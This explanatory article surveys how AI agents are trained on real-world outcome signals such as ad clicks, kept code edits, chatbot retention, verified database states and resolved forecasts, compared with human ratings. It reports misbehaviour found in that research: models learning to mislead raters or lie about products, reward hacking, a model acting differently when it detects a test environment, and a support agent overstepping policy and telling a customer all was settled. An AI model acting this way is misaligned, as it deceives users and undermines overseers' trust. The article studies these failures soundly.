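# Real-world outcome metrics such as revenue, retention and task completion as training signals for AI agents

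## Training on consequences instead of judgments

An AI agent is a program that acts on someone's behalf, for example by answering customers, editing code or issuing refunds. Today it is usually a large language model with access to software tools. Developers train it by scoring its actions and adjusting it toward those that score well. At first the scores came mostly from people's opinions of the output. Several companies now base them on what happens afterward, such as whether a reader clicks, a programmer keeps the edit or a customer renews. An *outcome metric* is a number that records such events after the agent acts. The *principal* is the person or company the agent acts for, whose results the metric records.

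Companies already train commercial models this way. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, which sells a code editor with a built-in AI agent, retrains its model on users' responses to the agent's edits. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used clicks to train a model that writes advertisements. *SalesLoop* (2026) presents a system that ranks sales leads and learns from which of them buy. In a 160-day live trial in two provincial markets, it raised conversions by 4.7% and 8.7%, though the smaller gain was only just statistically significant.

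### Policies, rewards and updates

These companies adjust a *policy*, the rule by which an agent chooses what to do in each situation. A chess beginner who takes every piece on offer is following a policy, even though it is a poor one. A language model's policy is a set of probabilities. Given a message x, the model assigns a probability π(y | x) to each possible reply y, and its weights (billions of adjustable numbers) determine those probabilities. A *reward* is a number assigned to what the policy did. Reinforcement learning changes the weights to increase the average reward the policy receives.

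In a simplified update, the model receives a customer's message and writes four replies, which a scoring procedure rates 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The training program subtracts the average, 0.5, which leaves +0.4, 0, −0.1 and −0.3. It then changes the weights slightly so that, for similar messages, the best reply becomes more probable and the two worst become less probable, each in proportion to its difference from the average. For a reply y to a message x, the change in the weights is proportional to (r − b) ∇ log π(y | x), where r is the reply's reward, b is the average reward, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which the weights must move to make that reply more probable. Training repeats this step over many messages.

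This arithmetic is the same wherever the 0.9 came from. A rating swayed by the rater's mood, a software test result and a bank transfer all enter as a number, and training moves the policy toward whatever behavior scored higher. The source matters because it affects which behavior that is.

### What a rater can see

The usual training signal for conversational models has come from *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Raters pick the better of two replies, and developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the score a reply would get and use it in place of the raters. In the common version, the difference between two replies' scores, r₁ and r₂, gives the probability that a rater prefers the first: P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). A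 reply that scores one point higher is therefore preferred about 73% of the time. Developers then train the conversational model, called the policy, against the reward model, which can score millions of replies that no person will read. They usually subtract a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because the reward model predicts poorly on replies unlike any the raters saw.

The score still approximates a person's opinion, however complex the system that produces it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether a human rates it as correct, and the reward it receives in training. Developers want correct answers, but they optimize the training reward, which is based on human judgments of correctness.

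Human raters' most basic limitation is that they judge an action before its consequences exist, as when a cook judges a cake by reading the recipe instead of tasting it. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) call such ratings "human prejudgement". They argue that this limits an agent's performance, because the agent gets no credit for a strategy better than its raters can recognize.

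Raters also have limited time and skill. Wen and colleagues showed raters a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and a model's argument for one answer. The raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments. Even before the model was trained with reinforcement learning, the raters were wrong about 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Programmers who had ten minutes to check a piece of code did better, but in a pilot study they wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

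It is less clear whether training then teaches a model to exploit this weakness. Wen and colleagues found that after RLHF, human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across their experiments while correctness barely changed. In one of the question-answering experiments, raters accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% after. But *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports bugs in the code that in their view made the training unrealistic and unusually prone to *reward hacking*, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not want. When they fixed the bugs and reran one experiment, the effect did not appear. They did this for only one experiment, and a longer post under the same title acknowledges that the evidence is "not comprehensive". The disputed training does not affect the figures from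 before RLHF, so the evidence of the raters' weakness holds even if RLHF did not teach the model to exploit it.

There is other evidence that a model can gain approval while becoming less honest. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF and counted four kinds of misleading language, including paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. After training, more than 80% of responses received the evaluator's top rating, an increase of 48%. On the Marketplace benchmark, all four kinds of misleading language also became more frequent. People can be persuaded to give high scores, so training a model to get high scores may teach it to persuade them.

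### One reply, scored three ways

Suppose a customer writes to a software company because she has paid twice for the same month. The company's agent can reply to her and issue refunds through the billing system. It might send a warm reply that apologizes, thanks her for her patience and promises the money within five days, while the refund command fails to run because it contains an error. Or it might write a curt "Refunded, sorry," and issue the refund.

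A rater who reads the two texts will probably prefer the warm one. Her score is a *judgment-based reward*, a score based on an opinion of the output, whether from a paid rater, a user or another model. The company could also show her the billing log, but she would need the time to read it and the knowledge to spot the error.

A *verifiable reward* is a score given by an automatic check inside a training environment. Here the environment would be a copy of the billing system filled with invented customers. After each reply, a script would check the database for exactly one refund, of the right amount, to the right account. The curt reply would earn 1 and the warm one 0, because the script checks the refund and not the tone. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Arora, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar environment for a customer-support agent, which scores what the agent's actions accomplish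 and inspects the system's internal state to guard against reward hacking. But a script covers only what its author thought to include, and an invented customer is a weak imitation of a real one. Jackson and colleagues remark that it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it.

Once the agent is answering real customers, its replies can be scored on recorded events. The customer who got the warm reply is still waiting for her refund after ten days and writes again, so the help desk logs a reopened ticket. The ticket that got the curt reply stays closed. The curt reply correctly scores higher, but the signal takes ten days to arrive. Renewal is a noisier signal, since either customer might leave because a competitor is cheaper or stay because she forgot to cancel. The result also depends on how the company defines a resolved ticket. If it counts a ticket as resolved after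 48 hours without a message from the customer, the warm reply passes too, and the outcome metric is wrong in the same way as the rater's judgment.

### The main outcome signals

Six signals account for much of what companies record. The delays below are rough, and vary with the product.

| Signal | Typical delay | Who records it | What it is meant to stand for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | Seconds | The platform that shows the link | Interest, often as a hint of a later purchase |
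| Accepted or kept edit | Seconds to accept; an hour to days to see whether it lasts | The editing software | Correct and useful work |
| Resolved ticket | Hours to weeks | The help-desk software, sometimes on the agent's own report | A solved problem |
| Completed task | Minutes to days | The system in which the task ends, or the user | Work the principal wanted done |
| Retention | A week to a year | The seller's account records | Lasting value to the customer |
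| Revenue | Minutes to months | The payment or sales system | Value to the buyer and gain to the principal |

Signals that arrive quickly tend to be distant proxies for the outcomes people want. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that advertisers care about purchases, but they used clicks instead because purchases are rare and the resulting numbers noisy. The *SalesLoop* trial shows how rare such events can be, as its system produced only 1.6 to 2.7 extra conversions per salesperson in 160 days. Each conversion was valuable because the product was an expensive durable good, but one salesperson's results would not provide enough data for a policy that needs thousands of scored examples.

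Some signals in the table mix human opinion with hard fact. A click, for example, is a logged event that also expresses, in a small way, the preference of the person who clicked. Jiang and colleagues accordingly place their method between RLHF and verifiable rewards, with thousands of Facebook users acting as raters.

### Thumbs-up and renewals

The table leaves out thumbs-up ratings because they are opinions, even though companies collect them from real users with real problems. The customer with the double charge may well press the button under the warm reply, because she presses it when she reads the promise of a refund, not when she receives the money. Unlike a paid rater, she knows what she wanted, but she knows no more than the rater about whether the refund went through.

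Users of Meta's chatbot can express their opinion of a message by leaving a heart, which seems to measure warmth more than helpfulness. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) reports that about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one. Hearts are concentrated in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often leave them to end a conversation kindly. A reward model trained to predict hearts was poor at telling factual responses from false ones. A chatbot trained heavily to maximize that model's score received 28% more hearts, but also said "bye" about four times as often.

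Silver and Sutton draw the line between consequences and judgments differently. They list "likes" among the signals grounded in the world, alongside profit and exam results, and they allow that people can supply grounded rewards by reporting how a cake tasted or whether a headache has gone. The cake example seems right, because the person is reporting a consequence she has experienced. Likes seem more doubtful, because a "like" may report such a consequence or only a reaction to a text she has just read. If the company asked the customer two weeks later whether her money had arrived, her answer would hardly be an opinion.

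Retention, meaning that a customer is still there after some period, falls between a choice and a consequence. Customers renew for poor reasons as well as good ones. But they decide after weeks or months of living with the results, so they can draw on facts that were hidden from them and from any rater when the agent replied. Some retention is hardly a choice at all, because a subscription that renews automatically counts as retention for as long as its owner does nothing.

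Users' opinions of a chatbot's responses may not predict retention well enough to replace it as a training signal. Han and colleagues tested the link, counting users as retained if they were active between the eighth and fourteenth day after first use. A rise of ten percentage points in a user's first-day rate of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of retention, and the same rise in thumbs-up with 5% higher odds. For a user with even odds of staying, an 8% increase in the odds would raise the probability from 50% to about 52%, which is a small change for so large a rise in a rare signal. The analysis controlled for factors such as first-day usage, but people who like a product may both press hearts and come back, without either causing the other. An alternative is to train on retention directly, but Han and colleagues caution that signals so delayed, or so loosely tied to any particular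 response, can be much harder to model.

### Where the weak point goes

Every signal in the table is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the actual goal. *Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once someone makes it a target. If a help desk pays its staff for each ticket they close, they will soon close many more tickets, and the count will no longer reflect how many customers got help.

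Goodhart's law applies to raters' approval as much as to revenue, so it alone does not favor either. Silver and Sutton expect agents that learn from consequences to exceed the limits that human raters impose. They also acknowledge that a single number cannot capture what a user wants. They propose a learned reward function that combines many signals relevant to the user's goal, such as heart rate, sleep and steps for fitness or exam results for learning Spanish, and adjusts the combination over time based on the user's reported satisfaction. This is a reasonable idea, though it still ultimately relies on human opinion, now to judge the metrics instead of the replies. A critical response, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, accepts that such agents could be very powerful but strongly rejects the suggestion that making them follow human wishes is straightforward.

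Training an agent on sales figures instead of ratings removes the dependence on what a rater can catch in three minutes. The training then depends on whoever chose the figure, the software that logs it, and the method for deciding which of the agent's thousands of actions led to the sale. It is unclear whether this avoids the limits of human judgment or shifts errors to places where fewer people check for them.

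## How deployed models are trained on clicks, edits, retention and completed tasks

To train a model on outcomes, a company needs thousands of scored examples and some reason to think that the model's behavior produced each result, rather than the season or the customer's mood. Meta, Cursor, the chatbot company Chai Research and Microsoft have published different ways to meet these needs. Meta and Chai fitted reward models to records of what users did. Cursor uses users' reactions to update its model within hours. Microsoft built simulated businesses in which a program can check whether the agent completed its task.

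### Clicks on ad text

Meta's model rewrites advertisements. An advertiser enters ad text, the model suggests variations, and the advertiser may run up to five versions, edit them or ignore the suggestions. Meta trained the early versions of the model by having a small language model (Llama 2 Chat, with 7 billion weights) imitate rewritten ads, some written by a larger model and some by contractors. This training gave the model no information about whether people would click on the ads it wrote.

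Raw click-through rates, the share of showings that lead to a click, would make a poor reward because they depend on the picture, audience and product as well as the text. Jiang and colleagues took their data from an older Meta tool that let advertisers test several hand-written texts for the same ad. The image, title and targeting stayed fixed, so a difference in click-through rate should come from the text, though perhaps not entirely, because Meta's delivery system decides who sees each version and may show them to different kinds of people. They kept English texts with at least 2,000 showings and built about 7 million pairs in which one text had a higher click-through rate than the other.

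They then fitted a reward model to the pairs, using the same formula that RLHF uses to turn a difference in scores into a probability. Training lowers the loss −log P, where P is the model's probability for the actual winner. The loss is 0.31 when the model scores the winner one point above the loser and 1.31 when it scores the winner one point below. Jiang and colleagues also tried predicting the click-through rate directly, but the resulting model was worse at ranking similar texts.

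The reward model picked the winner in only about 57% of the pairs it had not seen in training, compared with 50% for random guessing. Noisy labels are probably part of the reason. At a click-through rate of 3%, a text shown 2,000 times gets about 60 clicks, give or take 8 by chance, so two equally good texts will rarely tie, and one of them will be labeled the winner. A weak reward model can still be useful, because training averages its scores over many ads.

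The last step trained the ad writer itself. The objective was to make the average of this quantity as large as possible:

r(x, y) − β · KL(π(· | x), π_ref(· | x)) − α · length(y)

Here x is the advertiser's text, y is the model's rewrite, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities, π, have moved from those of the reference model, π_ref, an earlier copy that stays fixed. It is the logarithm of the ratio π/π_ref, averaged over the texts that the model writes. It is zero if the two models agree, and large if the model often writes texts that the reference model almost never would. This penalty keeps the rewrites close to the kind of text that the reward model can judge.

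The last term counts the tokens in the rewrite. Jiang and colleagues added it because the model tended to write increasingly long ads. β and α set how heavily each penalty counts. If α were 0.01, for instance, an 80-token ad with a score of 1.5 would end up with 0.7, and a 40-token ad with a score of 1.2 would end up with 0.8, so the shorter ad would score higher overall.

The training algorithm, *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), works in rounds. The model writes a batch of ads, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make ads that scored better than expected more likely, while discouraging large changes in probabilities within a single round. Even with both penalties, the score kept rising after the ads had begun to include irrelevant or repetitive text. Jiang and colleagues decided when to stop training using a second reward model, trained on different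 data, and a small set of human comparisons, so the method still relied on some of the human judgment it was meant to replace.

A ten-week randomized trial from February to April 2024 compared the click-trained model with the best imitation model among 34,849 American advertisers, with about half using each. Click-through rates were 6.7% higher with the click-trained model (p = 0.0296), roughly a rise from 3.1% to 3.3%. The standard error implies a 95% range from under 1% to about 13%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. A simpler calculation, which divides each group's total clicks by its total showings, gives a larger gain, from 3.04% to 3.44%.

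Advertisers with the click-trained model also created 18.5% more ad variations (an average of 19.9, against 16.8), but did not create more ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions better, even though the reward did not measure advertisers' preferences. But more variations give Meta's delivery system more to choose from, so some of the extra clicks may be due to the number of versions rather than better wording.

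The trial used clicks as a stand-in for purchases, which it did not measure. Jiang and colleagues' claim of a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment therefore depends on the additional clickers buying about as often as the others. The trial also did not measure whether the ads were accurate or what readers thought of them. The model was trained in a single round on old records, so it never learned from the performance of its own ads.

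### Edits that programmers keep

Cursor does run its training as a continuous loop. The simplest example is Tab, the part of its editor that predicts a programmer's next change and displays it for her to accept or ignore. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simplified reward for a model that should show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

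0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive exactly when p is above 25%. The model thus learns when to stay out of the way, though no one ever tells it the value of p. The reward Cursor actually uses is more complicated, and takes account of the size of the suggestion.

Such training works best with *on-policy data*, meaning data produced by the version of the model being updated. The update rule gives the right average only if the suggestions come from that version. Suppose last week's Tab often proposed long edits and today's seldom does. Last week's records contain many rejections of long edits, which the model has already learned to avoid, and few examples of what it does now. Cursor therefore has to release each new version to its users before it can take the next training step. For Tab, releasing a version and collecting its data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

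The retrained Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions probably hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If so, programmers got about as much help as before with about a fifth fewer interruptions.

In March 2026 Cursor described a similar loop for Composer, its coding agent, which can edit several files and run commands. Cursor records how users respond in the editor, converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards, and computes new weights. It then runs the new version on its own test suites, including one with tasks from its engineers' coding sessions, and releases it if scores don't drop significantly. These tests act as *guardrail metrics*, which must not get worse while training improves the main metric. The cycle takes about five hours. Jackson and colleagues write in their post on Composer that the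 signal is noisy even with fresh data and that progress requires large batches. Older data would make training harder and raise the risk of pushing a behavior past the point where it helps.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, agent edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency, the time users wait for a response, fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and their reliability is hard to judge because Cursor's post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. Cursor also had to fix the training twice after the agent learned to earn reward without doing better work.

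Composer learns only partly from users' reactions. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes large-scale reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions. The model attempts each task several times and is rewarded for correct, concise code that follows good engineering practice. It is also rewarded for style and communication, and penalized for habits such as creating a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. Cursor trained the next version, Composer 2.5, on 25 times as many synthetic tasks, so training on users' reactions does not appear to be replacing simulation.

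In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says the model can sometimes detect whether its environment is fake, and that it then behaves differently in training than in use. Live training avoids that problem but depends on quick user reactions. Cursor gets these for now because most sessions are short and users usually respond to an edit within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback, since the user will be judging a finished piece of work.

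### Conversations that continue

Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes an early attempt to improve such a chatbot with behavioral signals. The company's usual target was thirty-day retention, the share of users who are active on the thirtieth day after their first conversation. Measuring it takes a month, and each user must have the same chatbot throughout. So Irvine and colleagues trained their reward models on quicker signals, such as whether the user kept writing after a reply and whether she pressed the button to get a different one.

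The chatbot, a 6-billion-parameter model that Chai had trained further on novels, wrote four candidate replies, and a much smaller reward model chose the one to send. Despite the paper's title, the reward never changed the chatbot's weights. Irvine and colleagues call this method, known as best-of-N sampling, a first step toward PPO. It can only select from what the chatbot already writes, and it requires generating four replies for each one sent. Choosing among 16 candidates lengthened conversations by a further 13.6% but took four times as much computing as choosing among four.

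Chai ran a thirty-day test of whether better replies brought new users back. Three groups of users each had a different reward model, and a fourth had none. The table shows the changes relative to the fourth group.

| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Thirty-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
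| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that produced the longest conversations brought the smallest gain in retention. If Chai had measured only conversation length, which takes hours instead of a month, it would have picked the worst of the three models for retention. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so this order is likely but not certain. A possible explanation is that a reply can keep users talking without satisfying them, as when they write again to correct it.

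These gains are relative, so if 10% of users had stayed without a reward model, a 30% increase would raise that to 13%. The paper is also visibly a draft, with "X%" in place of some results. Its abstract links the retention gain to conversations up to 70% longer, but in the thirty-day test the system with the 30.3% retention gain lengthened conversations by only 16.8%.

In a side experiment at Chai, Irvine and colleagues found that conversations became 3% shorter when they delayed each reply by one second, and 6% shorter when they delayed it by two. People's reactions to a model therefore depend partly on its speed. Cursor's retrained agent was 10.3% faster, so some of the fall in dissatisfied messages could come from its speed rather than from better code.

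### A database in the right state

In one test case from *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026), a traveler who has booked a hotel suite for $1,450 asks for a deluxe room instead. Company policy requires a manager to approve the change before the support agent makes it. The open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B handled this request 20 times. In 15 of those runs, it changed the room without approval, refunded money, closed the ticket and told the traveler that everything was settled. A real traveler would probably have been delighted, so a thumbs-up, a closed ticket and perhaps even a renewal would all have rewarded the agent for breaking the rule.

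The traveler was a simulation inside ThinkingBox, a test environment that Microsoft built for such cases. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, describe its benchmark of 507 tasks at five fictional companies, among them a retailer, a hotel group and a car insurer. For each task the agent receives company policies and tools for reading and changing records, and a second language model plays the customer. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the correct final state. It applies several checks, each worth 0 or 1, and multiplies them:

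V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

One failed check makes the product 0. The agent may take any route, but it fails if it updates the wrong record, leaves out a required change or makes an extra one.

Microsoft's researchers then used V as the reward for training. They used *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which has the model attempt the same task several times, here eight, and subtracts the group's average from each score, as in the earlier example with four replies. If all eight attempts succeed or all fail, the model has no difference to learn from. So the researchers ran the untrained model on a larger set of tasks, none from the benchmark, and kept 187 that it solved only some of the time.

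The main training run, unlike Meta's, used no KL penalty to keep the model close to the original. Meta's reward came from a model that predicted clicks, and those predictions become unreliable on unfamiliar text. Comparing databases stays accurate for the things it checks, however unusual the agent's behavior becomes, so drifting from the original model is less likely to make the reward unreliable.

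After 50 training steps, the model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 51.70% to 60.78%, above GPT-6 Astra (58.31%) but below Claude Opus 5 (66.50%). The number of tasks it solved in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107. GPT-6 Astra solved 231 tasks in all 20 attempts, so it was far more consistent despite its lower average. In the hotel case, the trained model now left the booking and its payments alone every time.

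Training did not widen the range of tasks the model could solve. PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of the work, reports that the number of tasks the model solved at least once in 20 attempts fell slightly, from 453 to 446. The model seems to have become more reliable at tasks it could already solve sometimes. Reliability is most of what matters for a help desk, though improving it is a smaller achievement than learning new skills. The pattern may not be general, since the *Composer 2 Technical Report* found that training improved both the average attempt and the best of several.

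It is also uncertain how far the improvement carries over to other work. PyTorchKR notes that Microsoft's announcement describes the benchmark as a test on unfamiliar kinds of work, but that the documentation released with the code does not, and says the training tasks came from the same business areas as the benchmark. The 187 training tasks are not public.

### Completion in a test and in the world

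ThinkingBox can check whether a task is complete because its designers specified the correct final state in advance. They left out cases with several defensible resolutions, which are common in real support work. A company doesn't have correct results already written down for its incoming tickets, so someone would need to work out each one before a program could check for it.

Signs of completion that are easier to measure are not a good substitute for checking whether the task was done correctly. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by twelve models and found that in 81% of them the agent had changed some record and ended the conversation normally. In two thirds of the failures, the last tool the agent used reported no error. A business that scored its agent on tickets closed without incident could easily count many of these failures as successes.

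The simulated customers are easier to serve than real ones because they stay cooperative, never change their minds and do not misremember their details. However, the model that plays them sometimes makes things up. In an audit of 19,390 customer messages, two other language models flagged about 6% as containing unsupported or contradictory claims, and human reviewers confirmed roughly half of the flags they checked.

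For 477 of the 507 tasks, the check also doesn't cover what the agent tells the customer at the end. An agent could issue the correct refund, tell the customer it had refused, and still pass. The test ends before the customer could call again or take her business elsewhere, so a model trained there learns to get the records right but learns little about what happens to the customer afterward.

### Delay, noise and distance from the goal

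| System | Training signal | Delay | Noise | Distance from the real goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's ad writer | Which of two texts had the higher click rate | None in training, which used old records | High, since luck decides many close pairs | Far, because a click is only a step toward a purchase |
| Cursor's agent | Kept edits and users' follow-up messages | Usually under an hour, with updates about every five hours | High, hence the large batches | Fairly close, because users react to work they asked for |
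| Chai's reply selector | Continued chats and replies not retried | Seconds to minutes for the signals, thirty days to test retention | High for any one reply | Uncertain, since longer chats did not bring the best retention |
| ThinkingBox | Correct final database | None once the attempt ends | Low, though the simulated customer varies | Close to the task, but in an invented business |

The noisy signals are usable because there are so many of them. Meta had 7 million pairs, and Cursor's Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. ThinkingBox could use only 187 tasks because each verdict is nearly certain, but people had to prepare each task beforehand. A company with few customers and no answer key would have trouble copying either approach.

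Slow outcomes are harder to handle than noisy ones, because more data does not make them arrive sooner. In the thirty days that Chai needed to compare its reward models, a five-hour loop like Cursor's could release as many as 144 versions of an agent. By the time a company releasing that often knew which users had stayed, its data would come from a model it had replaced long ago and would be badly off-policy. This delay probably helps explain why none of the four systems learned directly from revenue or retention. Chai used retention only to choose among reward models it had already trained, and Meta's trial did not report sales.

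## What outcomes can teach that human raters cannot

Training on ratings moves a model toward whatever its raters value most, which may not be what works best. Suppose an agent that collects overdue bills can send a stern reminder, a friendly one or an offer to pay in three installments. Raters score these 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, but 40%, 45% and 70% of clients pay after receiving them. An agent trained on the ratings learns to send stern reminders, and further training only makes it do so more reliably. If it were trained on payments instead, it would learn to offer installments, as long as it sometimes tried that option.

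Silver and Sutton argue that human raters impose an "impenetrable ceiling" on an agent, and that only *grounded rewards*, signals that come from the environment itself, let it get past that ceiling. They extend the argument to human knowledge. An agent trained on expert answers 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago by Newton's laws. People moved past each view by testing it against the world. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go from the results of games against itself, found strategies that changed how people play. AlphaProof, which proves mathematical theorems, started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by trial and error against a proof checker.

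Human ratings limit a model less than it may seem, because people can recognize good work that they could not have produced. A mathematician can follow a proof she would never have found, so a model trained on her ratings could still become better than she is. The argument for training on outcomes is strongest where people cannot recognize good work either, as with the installments, whose merit becomes clear only when the money arrives. In chess and formal proof, the reward is exactly the goal, but Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier systems of this kind did not progress from such closed problems to open-ended ones.

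Silver and Sutton propose letting the user's satisfaction adjust the mix of signals to correct a badly chosen reward. If a fitness agent rewarded for steps nags a user into walking on a bad knee, her complaint should lower the weight on steps and raise the weight on pain. One complaint can redirect a lot of learning, so the method needs little human data. They expect such corrections to stop an agent told to make paperclips before it uses up the Earth's resources, though they admit there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". The correction works only if someone notices the harm in time, and Silver and Sutton also concede that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene.

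### How well raters see through a model

The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues is some of the better evidence that training can make a model harder to judge. Ten students checked programs without knowing whether the model had written them before or after RLHF, and earned more for correct verdicts. After RLHF, their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. This happened despite the students spending slightly longer on the post-RLHF programs and writing slightly more tests for them. Those programs were more tangled and hard to read, and the wrong ones often passed every test the students wrote.

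An automatic check set the training reward in this experiment. A program earned 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because it resembled the students' own checking. An automatic check can be as easy to fool as a hurried person. When they trained models on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

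The question-answering experiments are weaker evidence. Chandna and colleagues found that the training code cut the stories so short that in 86–88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model was never given the story. Training could therefore still make the model's answers more convincing, but it could hardly make them more accurate. When Chandna and colleagues restored the stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. The reward still came from a model of human preferences, so the rerun is also evidence for judgment-based training when the judge has the relevant facts.

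The longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team. They defend withholding the story from the reward model, arguing that real raters have no time to check long texts either. That seems a fair description of many raters, but it does not explain why the model being trained should also lack the story. The critics doubt that the bugs explain most of the effect on programs. They also accept the general danger and note that optimizing for users' feedback has already produced misleading behavior in commercial systems.

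### Ratings given after the consequences

A developer could keep the raters but ask for their ratings later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea in a simulated shop. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features of three sets, but the customer has to ask about them. Her utility is −1 if she buys a set without the feature she needs and 0 if she buys nothing. If she buys a suitable set, her utility is the price of the cheapest suitable set divided by the price she paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest was $400 gives 0.8.

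Liang and colleagues trained one chatbot on ratings given at the end of the conversation and another on ratings given after the customer learned whether her purchase met her need. For both chatbots, a larger language model played the customer and the rater. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings learned to claim that TVs had 8K resolution when they didn't. Its ratings rose during training while the customer's utility fell below zero.

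A customer's immediate rating reflects the utility she expects, E[U(s)], where the state of the world s is drawn from her own beliefs. The chatbot's words shape those beliefs. A hindsight rating draws s from a simulator that does not take the conversation as input. The chatbot can still influence which television she buys, but it can't change how good that television is in the simulation. The simulator may model televisions inaccurately, but its errors do not reward the chatbot for lying.

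Liang and colleagues then tested chatbots trained in these two ways on 200 people, using ten shopping scenarios. Ratings run from 1 to 5.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at the end of the chat | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the facts | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots about equally at the end of the chat. The purchases were imaginary, though, and participants who did not buy anything learned nothing further, so they would not have faulted a chatbot for talking them out of a good purchase. The method also depends on a simulator that can roughly predict outcomes. That is easy when a table lists each television's resolution, but Liang and colleagues expect long chains of cause and effect to require a more elaborate simulator.

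### Forecasts that the world has settled

Forecasting offers a cleaner test, because the world supplies the answer and the forecaster usually can't affect it. Most of this work scores forecasts with the *Brier score*, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower is better. If the true chance is q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

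which is lowest when p equals q. For an event with a 70% chance, an honest forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average, a shrug of 50% scores 0.25 and false certainty scores 0.30. A rater reading the forecasts in advance might well prefer the certain one.

Waiting for events would make training very slow, so researchers use questions that have already resolved and show the model only what was known beforehand. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, on 5,120 such questions generated from news. It used a related score based on logarithms, which also rewards honest probabilities. A separate model read later news to decide what had happened. This model never saw the forecasts, so its mistakes added noise, but the forecaster could not persuade it.

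*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained another open model, GLM-4.5-Air, to search for its own evidence at several dates before each event. The table compares Brier scores before and after training with those of a forecaster who gives every outcome the same probability. Questions in the lower two rows can have more than two possible outcomes and are scored on a different scale, so scores are comparable only within a row.

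| Model | Test | Before | After | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-32B | 500 questions generated from news | 0.243 | 0.198 | 0.25 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Forecast-Dojo | 0.731 | 0.626 | 0.771 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | FutureX | 0.612 | 0.528 | 0.680 |

Before training, Qwen3-32B did barely better than answering 50% to every question. Much of its problem was misplaced confidence. On the Metaculus questions, training cut the average gap between its stated probabilities and how often the events happened from 22 percentage points to 10. After training, it also beat a model from the same family with seven times as many weights, which scored 0.211.

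Other teams report similar gains. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, the forecasting company Mantic reports raising an open model's tournament score from 38.6 to 45.8, level with the best general models. A constant guess would have scored 22.3. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe a 14-billion-weight model they trained that matched or beat OpenAI's o1. They estimate that its bets on the prediction market Polymarket would have returned over 10%.

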